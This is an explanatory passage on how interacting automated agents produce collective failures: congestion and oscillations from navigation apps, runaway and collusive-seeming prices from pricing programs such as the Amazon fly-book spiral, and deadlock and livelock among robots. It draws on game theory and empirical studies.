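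If delays are not assumed to be linear, there is no limit to how much worse traffic can be when drivers choose their own routes than when a controller assigns them. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, and another takes 60 × x¹⁰ minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and needs 60 minutes. If a controller sent 21% of drivers along the first road, the rest would arrive in under six minutes, and the average would drop to about 17 minutes. Roughgarden and Tardos found that even in such networks, the total travel time of selfish drivers is never more than a controller would need to route twice as many cars.

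Actual cities seem to be well below the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports an estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for Singapore, using a measure that can overstate the price of anarchy but not understate it. At those values, perfect coordination would save drivers at most 10% to 18% of their travel time. The paper also proves, for a broad class of networks, that the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic, so selfish routing does most of its damage at levels in between. In very light traffic, drivers can take their quickest routes without delaying each other, and in very heavy traffic even a central controller has few good options.

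### When everyone reacts to the same old report

These results describe traffic that has already reached equilibrium. If travel times reach drivers late, it may never get there.

Suppose 1,000 drivers choose each morning between two identical roads, A and B. Each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. An even split gives everyone a 20-minute trip, which is the lowest possible average. The drivers use an app that reports the previous day's times. On the first morning, 600 drivers happen to take road A, so road A takes 22 minutes and road B takes 18.

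The table shows how many cars use road A under three fixed rules. Under the first, every driver takes the road that was faster yesterday. The second staggers the updates, so only a fifth of the drivers on each road see and follow the report each morning. Under the third, everyone sees the report, but only 4% of all drivers switch to the faster road for each minute of difference in travel time.

| Rule | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
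|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone switches | 600 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A fifth see the report | 600 | 480 | 584 | 467 | 574 |
| 4% switch per minute of difference | 600 | 440 | 536 | 478 | 513 |

Under the first rule, everyone crowds onto one road from the second day on, and every trip takes 30 minutes. Each report is accurate when it is issued, but drivers make it wrong by reacting to it. Staggering shrinks the swings but doesn't end them. They settle at about 556 cars on one road and 444 on the other, which adds only a few seconds to the average trip. The third rule ends the swings because drivers react less as the gap closes.

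The third rule works only if there are few enough drivers. With 1,500 drivers on the same roads and the same 4% rule, the number of cars on road A goes from 850 to 610, then 946, 476 and 1,134. Each minute of difference now moves 60 cars instead of 40, so each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix.

Designers of traffic simulations also face this problem. In *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, Cabannes (2022) simulated individual vehicles on the I-210 freeway corridor near Los Angeles, which more than 75,000 vehicles enter in the peak hour. The simulation updated travel times every minute. If it had updated them only every 20 minutes, app users would have kept entering a road after it had filled up.

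Cabannes then raised the share of app users between one origin and one destination from 10% to 90%. To see how close traffic was to equilibrium, he measured how much time the average driver could still save by switching routes. This amount generally fell as more people used the app, but it rose slightly at 30%, 50%, 80% and 90%. Cabannes attributes these rises to directions that accounted for past and current traffic but not for the app's own effect on it. Many users followed the same advice to a road that looked fast, but it was slow by the time they got there.

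*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) models the same feedback between traffic and advice. In that model, real-time directions can reduce how much traffic the network carries, and cars that cannot enter wait in a queue at the entrance.

### What navigation apps do to traffic

Much of the research on apps comes from Alexandre Bayen's group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, 2017) models traffic with varying shares of drivers who follow an app's shortest route. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) reproduces its figures for Los Angeles. App routing could add 340,000 vehicle-miles an hour to local roads, a threefold increase, while reducing traffic on high-capacity roads by only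 10%. Small streets normally carry so little traffic that a modest diversion from a freeway can overwhelm them. Total distance driven still fell because the routes were more efficient, so drivers can benefit on average even when people who live near the shortcuts are worse off.

The shortcuts also stop saving time at fairly low levels of app use. A simple freeway example in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility* (2017) reached equilibrium when about 17% of drivers used an app. In Cabannes's model of the Los Angeles area, one side road saved app users time until about 35% of drivers had the app, after which it was as congested as the alternatives. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated three cities and found that high adoption caused a different problem by concentrating vehicles on fewer roads.

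Cabannes used a small version of Braess's network to show that whether apps help depends on which roads the other drivers know. One hundred cars cross the network, and app users know every road. If drivers without the app know only the route over the link, they all take it, and app users shorten everyone's trip by spreading out to the other two routes. If those drivers instead know only the two outer routes, they split evenly between them, which is close to the best plan, and app users lengthen everyone's trip by taking the link.

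With the delays Cabannes chose, a trip takes 3.75 units of time in both cases when everyone has the app. Without any apps, it takes 4.25 units in the first case and 3.5 in the second. The app follows the same rule in both cases, so whether it helps depends on what drivers were doing before they had it.

### Diversion or just more cars?

The best-documented changes outside simulations are on the I-210. On the afternoon of 10 March 2014, the freeway slowed until parallel streets took about the same time, and the two times then stayed nearly equal from four to five o'clock, as in a Wardrop equilibrium. Between 2013 and 2017, evening traffic leaving the freeway grew by half at one exit that apps often recommended and tripled at another. From 2014 to 2015, trips on the parallel streets became about 20% slower, while the freeway trip stayed at around 15 minutes.

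These measurements are consistent with drivers moving from the freeway to side streets, but they do not show how much of that shift the apps caused. A road detector counts cars but does not record where they came from or whether their drivers were using an app. Cabannes thinks growth in local demand alone is unlikely to explain a tripling. He suggests that the freeway did not speed up because new drivers may have taken the freed space, or because too few cars may have left to make a difference.

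Separating diversion from demand is harder in Fremont, a city between Silicon Valley and its commuter towns. A vehicle-tracking study found that 10% of the traffic expected on the I-680 freeway during the 2019 afternoon rush was using two local roads instead. But Silicon Valley had gained 152,000 jobs and only 28,000 homes between 2014 and 2018, and 86,000 of the new workers lived north or east of Fremont. Many of them would have had to drive through or past the city even without an app. More traffic and better directions also reinforce each other, because an app would not normally direct drivers off a freeway that is moving well.

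The mayor of Leonia, New Jersey, said that daily traffic on one road rose from 4,000 vehicles in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017. Engineers design roads of that type for fewer than 6,300 a day. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 90 news articles about similar complaints of congestion and safety problems. Such articles are good evidence that the harm occurs but poor evidence of how often, because reporters seldom write about streets where nothing changed.

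There is also evidence that apps reduce delay. Google Maps' own 2021 study of Salt Lake City found average reductions of 6.5% in travel time and 1.7% in carbon dioxide emissions, although outsiders cannot replicate the study. Apps can also take cars off the road. *Navigating Change*, by Jerch, La Nauze and Peng, compared 128 transit systems that gained live tracking in Google Maps at different times. Three years after the feature arrived, ridership per person was 14% higher, and commuting surveys showed people switching away from cars.

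The cleanest experiment so far is a six-month trial of Google Maps in ten American cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city the researchers picked about 100 congested stretches of road. On some days the app gave its normal directions, and on others it steered drivers away from those stretches whenever an alternative took about the same time. Because each city switched back and forth between the two kinds of directions, growth in demand cannot explain the result.

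The trial changed the directions for less than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars. The 0.35% increase saves roughly six seconds on a half-hour trip, and drivers who did not use the app also benefited. The trial shows that some of the delay under ordinary directions is avoidable. It could not test whether cities would be better off without navigation apps, because the app was running every day.

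Bayen and Cabannes both worked with Google on the trial. Bayen had proposed years earlier that apps deliberately spread drivers over several routes, according to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018). Simulations suggest that larger gains are possible. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) compares a coordinated system built on language models with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, on New York's road network. The coordinated system spread out traffic that bunched up in the centre under Dijkstra's algorithm. The two systems differ in both coordination and routing technology, so the comparison doesn't show how much a language model adds.

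### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

The Google trial worked by raising the penalty that the app assigned to certain roads. This penalty acts like a toll but involves no money. Economists have recommended monetary tolls for about a century. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) explain in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* that drivers' own choices fail to minimise total travel time because drivers are not charged for the delay they impose on others.

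If a road takes ℓ(x) minutes with x cars on it, one more car lengthens everybody's trip by ℓ′(x), the slope of the delay function, and so adds x × ℓ′(x) minutes in total to the other drivers' trips. Roughgarden and Tardos restate an older result that if drivers count this added delay as part of their own travel time, the equilibrium is the best plan. The result holds for ordinary delay functions, including all linear ones.

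In Braess's network, a narrow road carrying T cars takes T/100 minutes to drive, and each car on it adds a total of about T/100 minutes to the other drivers' trips. The best plan puts 2,250 cars on each narrow road, so the toll on each should be worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time. The link route then takes 45 minutes of driving plus two tolls, which is equivalent to 90 minutes. Each old route takes 67.5 minutes plus one toll, which is also equivalent to 90. No driver would gain by switching, and the average drive falls from 80 minutes to 64.7.

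The navigation apps can keep the same rule and take the toll as an additional input. But each driver's toll and travel time together are now equivalent to 90 minutes, up from 80, so drivers benefit only if they get something back from the revenue. Closing the link would be nearly as good as the toll, since it would cut trips to 65 minutes without charging anyone.

Tolls have reduced traffic in real cities. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026), a study of the charge that New York introduced in 2025, reviews earlier schemes in which drivers pay to enter a city centre. Traffic fell by roughly 20% in Stockholm, where many people switched to public transport, and by a similar amount in London. These tolls worked at least partly by reducing the number of car trips. Braess's toll moves trips to other roads without reducing their number, and no city has tested that effect separately on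 this scale.

Towns that cannot charge tolls have tried other measures. Leonia closed 60 streets to through traffic at rush hour in January 2018, but local businesses suffered and a state court struck the restrictions down that year. Fremont put up stop signs and built speed bumps. Like a toll, these discourage drivers from taking a route, but they do it by slowing drivers down and raise no revenue. In Cabannes's simplified model of Fremont, the best set of such measures raises the share of commuters who stay on the freeway from 80% to 85% and lengthens their trip by a minute.

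Tolls also don't reduce the swings that delayed information causes. In the example with two identical roads, the equilibrium is already the best plan, so a toll can't improve on it. A toll based on yesterday's congestion would make the swings worse by doubling the difference in cost that drivers see between the roads. The 4% rule, which settled down with 1,000 drivers, would then produce growing swings.

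### Drivers that learn

Nothing so far has required an agent that learns. One can now put learning drivers on the same roads and see what changes.

A driver's regret is their average trip time minus the average they would have had by always taking the best single route in hindsight, given what everyone else did. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks towards zero over time, and several simple learning algorithms guarantee this. Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) proved that, for a large class of games, the worst-case limits on the price of anarchy also apply to no-regret learners, even if they never reach an equilibrium.

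The proof is short. Let C be the total travel time today and C* the total under the best plan. Let cᵢ be driver i's time today, and dᵢ the time the same driver would need after switching alone to the route that the best plan prescribes. Roughgarden calls a game smooth if there are two numbers, λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that for every possible pattern of traffic

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ λ × C* + μ × C

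The condition limits how much other drivers' bad choices can spoil the best plan for someone who follows it alone. In equilibrium no driver gains by switching, so cᵢ ≤ dᵢ for everyone. Adding up over all drivers gives

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ λ × C* + μ × C

and moving μ × C to the left-hand side gives

C ≤ λ / (1 − μ) × C*

For linear delays and many small drivers, λ and μ follow from basic algebra. Suppose a road's delay is proportional to its traffic, with x cars today and y under the best plan. The road then adds an amount proportional to x × y to the left-hand side of the smoothness condition. Since (y − x/2)² cannot be negative, x × y is at most y² + x²/4. So λ is 1, μ is 1/4, and the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − 1/4) = 4/3, as Roughgarden and Tardos found. If each driver is large enough to slow a road noticeably, λ is 5/3, μ is 1/3, and the limit rises to 5/2.

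The proof uses the equilibrium only to show that cᵢ ≤ dᵢ. A no-regret learner meets this condition on average over time, apart from an error that shrinks to zero, because always driving the best plan's route is one of the fixed choices used to measure regret. Averaging the same inequalities over many days therefore gives the same limit.

The theorem applies whenever drivers have low regret, whatever learning algorithm they use, and even if they follow fixed rules and do not learn. Drivers who herd between two identical roads have too much regret for it to apply. They spend 30 minutes every day, while a driver who always stayed on road A would have alternated between 30 minutes and 10, averaging 20. Their regret is therefore ten minutes a trip, and their total time is 1.5 times the minimum, above the 4/3 limit.

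### When learners overreact

Drivers that learn can have the same problem. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a common learning method called multiplicative weights. Each driver keeps a weight for every road and picks a road with probability proportional to its weight. After each trip, the slower a road was, the more the driver reduces its weight. The learning rate, or step size, is a constant that sets how strongly the weights react.

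With two roads whose delays are proportional to traffic, and very many drivers who all start with the same weights, the whole system reduces to one formula. If x is the share of drivers on the first road today and b is the share at equilibrium, tomorrow's share is

x / (x + (1 − x) × e^(a(x − b)))

The number a is larger when there are more drivers or the learning rate is higher. If the first road is too crowded, x is greater than b, so the exponential term is greater than 1 and the road loses drivers.

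If two roads are identical, b is 50%. Suppose 60% of drivers start on the first road. If a is 6, that share goes from 60% to 45%, 52%, 49% and 51%, and soon settles at 50%. With two thirds more drivers, a is 10, and the share goes from 60% to 36%, 70%, 24% and 81%. It ends up alternating between about 14% and 86%, and total travel time is about 50% higher than at equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the change from settling to alternating happens at a = 8. As demand grows further, almost all drivers end up on one road one day and the other road the next, and total travel time approaches twice the minimum.

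Traffic patterns become more complex when the roads differ. When 70% of drivers use the first road at equilibrium, rising demand leads first to a two-day cycle, then to a four-day cycle, and finally to chaos. In a chaotic system, two histories can repeatedly come extremely close and then separate, so forecasts soon become useless. For any unequal pair of roads of this kind, chaos sets in once demand is high enough, however small the learning rate.

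The price of anarchy in all these examples is 1, because the equilibrium is the best plan. Average traffic on each road over many days equals its equilibrium level, so a traffic department that looked only at monthly averages would conclude that the roads were perfectly balanced.

Roughgarden's theorem does not apply here because, with a fixed learning rate, regret stops shrinking once the swings begin. Drivers can restore the guarantee by lowering their learning rate over time, but with many drivers, traffic can stay chaotic for an arbitrarily long time before then. If demand keeps growing as the learning rate falls, the chaos may never end.

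The instability does not depend on learning either. Because all the drivers update together, tomorrow's split depends only on today's. If every learner were replaced with a fixed-rule agent that puts today's split into the formula and picks a road with the resulting probability, traffic would change from day to day in the same way, including the chaos. The roads and the demand determine where the equilibrium lies and how far it falls short of the best plan. Whether traffic reaches that equilibrium depends on how strongly drivers react to the last report and how many react at once.

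## What goes wrong when pricing programs follow fixed rules?

Drivers who overreact to travel times can, at worst, all take the same road. Prices have no such limit, so two sellers' programs that react to each other's prices can keep pushing them in one direction.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon in April 2011. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91.

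Eisen kept checking the page until he had worked out both rules. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

which is an increase of about 26.8%. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* (2011) gives bordeebook's price at the start as $2,198,177.95. Applying the two rules from there produces these prices, in millions of dollars.

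| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 4.48 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 7.21 | 9.16 |
| 8 | 11.59 | 14.73 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

The calculated price for round ten is within $50 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Ten rounds also fits the dates in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which says Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April.

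The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Rising 26.8% a round, a price of $134.97 would take about 41 rounds to reach the level Eisen's lab first saw. If the spiral had started from a similar price, it had run for about six weeks without anyone looking at it. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) found that the price had risen again after the reset, to $237.19 on 23 April.

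Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and charged enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit. Each rule gives a reasonable price as long as the other seller's price does not change, so the spiral is an emergent failure. The programs almost certainly did not learn, since the multipliers stayed the same for over a week and Eisen could predict the next price to five significant digits. This is much better evidence of fixed rules than anything in the trading records from May 2010. The harm was slight, because anyone who needed the book could buy a used copy.

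### When prices run away

Suppose one seller charges a times its rival's price and the rival charges b times the first seller's. Each round multiplies both prices by a × b, so after n rounds a starting price P has become

P × (a × b)ⁿ

When two sellers each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's, a and b, prices grow without limit if a × b is greater than 1, shrink towards zero if it is less than 1, and stay where they started if it is exactly 1. With bordeebook still charging 1.270589 times profnath's price, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21% to stop the growth, because 1 ÷ 1.270589 is about 0.787. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, a × b is 0.9801 and prices halve about every 35 rounds.

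Eisen noted that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices. A cap is one such check. If profnath's program had been capped at $200, its price would have stopped there and bordeebook's at $254.12, so a cap on one program is enough to limit both prices. But the cap would then have set the book's price at $200, whatever the book was worth to buyers.

A minimum price equal to the seller's cost makes a downward spiral harmless but does not stop an upward one. If both sellers undercut by 1% and neither will go below a cost of $10, both end up at $10, the price expected under textbook competition. If one seller's cost is $8, the other still stops at $10 and the lower-cost seller settles at $9.90.

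### Price wars that start again

If some buyers never compare sellers, a seller can stop undercutting and raise its price, so prices do not have to fall all the way to cost. Around 2000, a group at IBM Research studied what happens when every seller's program follows this logic. They had an early example of automated undercutting in the online bookshop Books.com, whose program looked up a book's price at three larger competitors and typically undercut the lowest by 1% of the retail price.

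In *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart simulated five sellers of an identical product that costs each of them 0.5. Every buyer will pay up to 1. Three quarters of the buyers use a comparison site and buy from the cheapest seller, and the rest pick a seller at random. Each seller's program has all this information, along with its competitors' current prices, and sets the price that will earn the most until a competitor changes its own. The program is a planner, but it does not account for how the others will respond.

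If all five sellers charge 0.80, each gets a fifth of the buyers and earns 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per buyer in the market. A seller that drops its price to 0.798 gets all the bargain hunters and a fifth of the other buyers, or 80% of buyers in total, and earns about 0.24. So it undercuts the others, and the next seller does the same.

The cheapest seller earns 0.8 × (p − 0.5), which shrinks as the price p falls. A seller that gives up on bargain hunters can charge 1 to its 5% of the buyers and earn 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The two profits are equal at p = 0.53125. Near that price, the next program to update raises its price to 1, and the others follow until only the cheapest seller still has a low price. That seller can then raise its price to just below 1 without losing its customers, and the undercutting starts again.

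The cycle depends on having some buyers who compare prices and some who don't. If every buyer compared prices, competition would push prices down to cost, and if none did, every seller would charge 1. With a mixture, no set of fixed prices is stable, because some seller can always gain by changing its price.

Buyers do not do especially well from the sellers' permanent price war. The lowest price falls steadily from 1 to 0.53 and averages about 0.77. The sellers earn about twice as much as they would in Greenwald and Kephart's comparison equilibrium, where each seller draws its price at random from a calculated distribution, and about half as much as a cartel would.

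In one simulation of these price wars, a seller that updated five times as often as the other four earned roughly three times as much as each of them, because it undercut them more often than they undercut it. Greenwald and Kephart expected an arms race in which sellers would flood comparison sites with requests for prices. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes how requests could also multiply without an arms race. Books.com worked out its price only when a buyer asked for it, by checking competitors such as Borders. If Borders had done the same, each shop's request could have triggered one from the other, endlessly, as in a mail loop.

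### Sellers that experiment or look ahead

The IBM group also tried a program that needs no information about buyers or competitors. It raises or lowers its price in small steps, continuing in the same direction while profit rises and reversing when profit falls. This hill climber counts as a very simple learning agent because it uses feedback to adjust its stored price and direction.

Hill climbers kept prices close to the monopoly level. When two of them take turns undercutting each other, each gets about the same share of the bargain hunters over time, so their profits change mainly with the price. Higher prices therefore bring higher profits more often than not.

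Such a market is easy to exploit. Kephart and colleagues used a slightly different set of buyers, for which each of five sellers would earn 0.05 in a cartel. They gave one seller a different program from the other four and recorded that seller's average profit.

| The lone seller's program | Against four undercutters | Against four hill climbers |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutter | 0.0337 | 0.0690 |
| Hill climber | 0.0136 | 0.0387 |

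Undercutting earns more in both columns. So if every seller picks the more profitable program, all five undercut and earn 0.0337 each, less than the 0.0387 they would each have earned if all had been hill climbers.

A seller that could foresee retaliation might not undercut its competitor. Kephart and colleagues gave sellers this foresight with Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each possible price will earn, now and later, given the competitor's current price. It gives future profits less weight than present ones, by an adjustable amount. These experiments had two sellers, which would have earned 0.125 each as a cartel.

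| Pair of sellers | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutters | 0.0892 | 0.0892 |
| Q-learner and undercutter | 0.1089 | 0.1076 |
| Two hill climbers | 0.1127 | 0.1127 |
| Two Q-learners | 0.1254 | 0.1171 |

The Q-learner learned to shorten its price war with an undercutter. It undercut by small steps until the other seller's price fell below 0.196, then cut its own price straight to 0.037. The undercutter's best immediate response was then to raise its price to the monopoly level of 0.5, so the sellers skipped the least profitable part of the cycle. Prices kept cycling even after the learner had settled on a policy and neither program was changing its rule.

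Two Q-learners usually converged on similar policies when future profits counted for little. When future profits counted for more, they came close to an unequal arrangement that favoured one of them, but their policies kept changing slightly and unpredictably around it. Prices then stayed above 0.44, and the two sellers together earned about 97% of what a cartel would.

Greenwald and Kephart also tried two kinds of no-regret learner, with two sellers each time. One kind cycled between high and low prices much as the undercutters did, while the other converged on the random-price equilibrium. So price wars in this model do not require learning, and learning may shorten them, end them or leave them largely unchanged. Where it shortened them, the sellers gained and the buyers paid more.

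### High prices from a fast response

In the IBM simulations, the undercutters treat their competitors' prices as fixed. A person who sets prices for a seller that changes them slowly may instead expect competitors to react. If a competitor's program will respond to any price cut within the hour, the cut wins few customers, so there is little reason to make it.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives an example in which a program that always undercuts a competitor raises both retailers' prices. Without algorithms, the two retailers would each charge $15. One of them installs a program that always charges $3 less than the other. The other retailer cannot avoid being undercut, so it chooses the price that earns it the most given the $3 gap. That price might be $20, in which case the retailer with the program charges $17.

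The economists behind this argument, Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, work out a case with exact numbers. Two sellers have no costs, and each sells

1 − own price + other seller's price

If one seller charges q, the other earns the most by charging (1 + q) / 2. When both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Now let the second seller's program apply that response rule immediately, while the first seller can change its price only once a week. If the first seller charges p, it sells

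1 − p + (1 + p) / 2 = 1.5 − 0.5p

and its profit, p × (1.5 − 0.5p), is highest at p = 1.5. The program answers with 1.25. Both prices are now supra-competitive, meaning above the level that one-shot competition would produce. The slow seller earns 1.125 and the fast one about 1.56, so both gain at the buyers' expense.

In this model the slow seller has no reason to catch up. If both sellers updated equally often and neither committed to a rule, prices would return to 1. The slow seller anticipates its rival's response, so the IBM group's arms race does not occur.

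If both sellers have fast programs and each commits to a rule, prices can go higher still. Suppose each program charges 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both prices settle at 1.5, the price a cartel would charge here, and neither seller can gain by switching rules. Unlike the fly-book rules, this pair is stable, because each program passes on only a third of any change in the other's price. Brown and MacKay also prove that suitable rules can support almost any price, including low ones, so the theory alone does not predict that prices will rise. They expect high prices because programs normally follow a competitor's price up as well as down, and because the rules that sellers found by trial and error in simulations tended to produce high prices.

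### Evidence from five retailers

Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They do not say which retailer is which. Two of the five changed prices at all hours, one changed them only in the early morning, and two changed them mainly just after midnight on Sunday.

The fast retailers appeared to respond to the slow ones. Brown and MacKay compared weeks when one of the Sunday retailers changed a product's price with weeks when it did not. In the three days after a change, the two fastest retailers changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often.

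Retailers that changed prices less often also charged more for identical products. Compared with the fastest retailer, the other fast one charged about 7% more, the one that repriced daily 10% more, and the two that repriced weekly 28% and 33% more. Brown and MacKay found little sign that delivery costs explained the gaps. But customers may prefer some retailers for other reasons, and comparing five companies cannot separate the effect of pricing speed from that of their other differences.

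Their model, fitted to these data and to market shares inferred partly from Google searches, implies that average prices were 5.2% higher than if all five retailers had set prices simultaneously. The model assumes that fast retailers respond before slower ones have made many sales. In the data, they took two or three days to respond, during which a price cut could still attract customers, so the true effect may be smaller.

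### Matching a rival's price

A promise to match any competitor's price can raise prices, even though it sounds like a guarantee of low ones. In the two-seller example, suppose the fast program copies the slow seller's price, p. The slow seller then sells 1 − p + p = 1 unit whatever it charges, so it raises its price to the cartel price of 1.5, where buyers start to leave the market. If the sellers copy each other, the product of their multipliers is 1, and any starting price can persist.

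In Brown and MacKay's first model, the matching rule would not last without commitment, because a seller facing a price of 1.5 earns more by charging 1.25. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) study a firm that keeps the same program for a long time. They find that if the program matches prices immediately, the cartel price is the only equilibrium. They cite some experimental support from laboratory studies by Deck and Wilson, in which people who used automatic price matching earned more than people who set prices by hand.

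The fast firm can earn more with a rule other than matching. In a numerical example from the 2025 paper, the firms would charge 1.00 under competition and 2.00 as a cartel. The fast firm's program charges 1.93 if the other firm charges 2.15, and otherwise charges whatever earns the most at that moment. The slower firm can't earn more at any other price, so it charges 2.15. The fast firm earns 1.21, compared with 0.75 under competition and 1.00 in a cartel, while the slower firm earns 0.76. Buyers can end up worse off than if the two firms had colluded.

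The fast firm can push the slower firm's price above the competitive level even if the slower firm doesn't know the rule. In another version of the model, the slower firm adjusts its price by trial and error and sees only its own sales and profits. Whenever it tries a lower price, the fast firm's program lowers its price too, so the experiment appears to fail. The fast firm's fixed rule causes the harm, even though the slower firm is learning.

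It is uncertain whether anyone does this. MacKay told WTOP in *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more* (2026) that the research did not look at which companies use the practice. In a related case, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023 over a secret algorithm that allegedly identified products whose prices competitors tended to match, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*.

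### Collusion or ordinary pricing?

In everyday use, collusion means that sellers agree to keep prices high. Sellers can use fixed pricing rules to carry out such an agreement, and the US Justice Department has prosecuted people who used algorithms to fix prices on Amazon. But the sellers in Brown and MacKay's models make no agreement.

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without communicating, usually because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Greenwald and Kephart used the term for their hill climbers, and added that this was legal because the programs did not communicate.

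Brown and MacKay's first model does not fit even this looser description. They excluded rules that depend on past behaviour or that punish a small price cut with a sudden large one. Each seller does the best it can given the other's rule, which is ordinary strategic pricing. The rules also look competitive from outside, because nobody could tell them from normal reactions to a competitor without detailed knowledge of demand.

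The 2025 model is harder to classify. Like a cartel, it has a target price and a punishment, but one firm designs both while the other only protects its short-term profit. Brown and MacKay call this "coercion", which seems more accurate than "collusion".

The distinction matters because competition law mostly targets agreements. The Brookings article, also about Brown and MacKay's research, says that traditional antitrust enforcement does not apply to cases like the $3 rule. Buyers also have trouble detecting the problem. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) imagine a shopper who finds the same allergy pills for $17, $14 and $13 and assumes that $13 must be the competitive price, although all three prices could be above the competitive level.

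### How common are simple rules?

The number of sellers who use fixed pricing rules is hard to estimate, because sellers keep their programs private and outsiders have to infer the rules from price changes. Brookings reports that independent sellers on Amazon often use simple rules, such as matching or undercutting a competitor. Small sellers can rent the software. Brown and MacKay (2025) describe one company that sells a basic version with hourly updates and a premium version that responds to competitors within 90 seconds. They add that firms revise their rules far less often than the programs change prices, so the programs follow the same rules for long periods.

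The most direct evidence suggests that these programs lower prices at first. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* follows sellers on an online marketplace before and after they adopted repricing software. Their own prices fell by about 17%, and prices in the markets where they sold fell by about 10%, as one would expect from programs that mostly undercut competitors.

The companies that make the software have responded with "resetting" strategies, which raise the price at regular intervals in the hope that competitors will follow. In the IBM model, prices jumped back up only when undercutting stopped being profitable. A resetting rule schedules the jump, so it can happen earlier, while prices are still well above cost. The study finds that these resets are effective at getting competitors to raise their prices. The average price buyers pay then depends on how often the programs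 reset and how far prices fall in between. The people who write the rules choose at least how often the resets happen.

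## Why do robots with correct plans block one another?

Robots that share a floor or a road can come to a standstill. A robot that stops whenever the way ahead is occupied will not hit anything, but several such robots can block each other, each waiting for another to move.

When robots with correct plans block one another, they are in a deadlock, a state in which each waits for another and none can move. In 1971 the computer scientists Edward Coffman, Michael Elphick and Arie Shoshani identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. They were writing about programs competing for a computer's memory and devices, but the conditions apply equally well to robots competing for floor space.

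### Four robots at a crossing

Suppose four delivery robots reach a crossing at the same moment, one from each direction. They all keep to the right and need to go straight on. The crossing has four squares, and each robot has to drive over two of them. Each robot enters its next square if that square is empty and otherwise waits. All four enter their first square and then stop.

| Robot heading | Stands on | Needs next | Robot in the way is heading |
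|---|---|---|---|
| North | South-east | North-east | West |
| West | North-east | North-west | South |
| South | North-west | South-west | East |
| East | South-west | South-east | North |

Each robot has taken the shortest route and hit nothing, and any of them would have crossed without trouble alone. All four of Coffman's conditions hold:

- Exclusive use: only one robot fits on a square.
- Holding while waiting: each robot stays on its first square until the second is free.
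- No forced release: nothing can make a robot give up its square.
- Circular waiting: the chain of robots waiting for one another leads back to where it started.

Removing any one condition frees the robots. If a bridge carried the north–south lanes over the others, two robots could use the same square of the map at once. If robots had to stay outside until both their squares were free, none would block a square while waiting. If a dispatcher could order the northbound robot to back out, the eastbound robot would drive through the vacated square, and the others would follow in turn. If the crossing admitted only three robots at a time, one would always have an empty square ahead.

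None of these remedies requires a smarter robot. A trained policy might keep a robot from entering the crossing at a bad moment, but no policy can free four robots that already stand on these squares and cannot reverse.

Right-of-way rules can also leave vehicles waiting for one another in a circle. At an American four-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so all four must yield. Human drivers break the tie by waving or creeping forward, but a program that follows the rule literally needs its own way to do so.

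### Sidestepping and freezing

Robots can also block one another while they keep moving. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and both step aside towards the same wall. They still face each other, so both step back again. Engineers call this livelock, because the agents keep acting but make no progress. An alarm triggered by stationary robots would not go off.

Two robots that keep blocking each other can get past by choosing sides at random. If each robot tosses a coin, they succeed on half of their tries, and the chance that they are still stuck after five tries is 1 in 32. A rule that every robot keeps to the right works on the first try, and neither solution involves learning.

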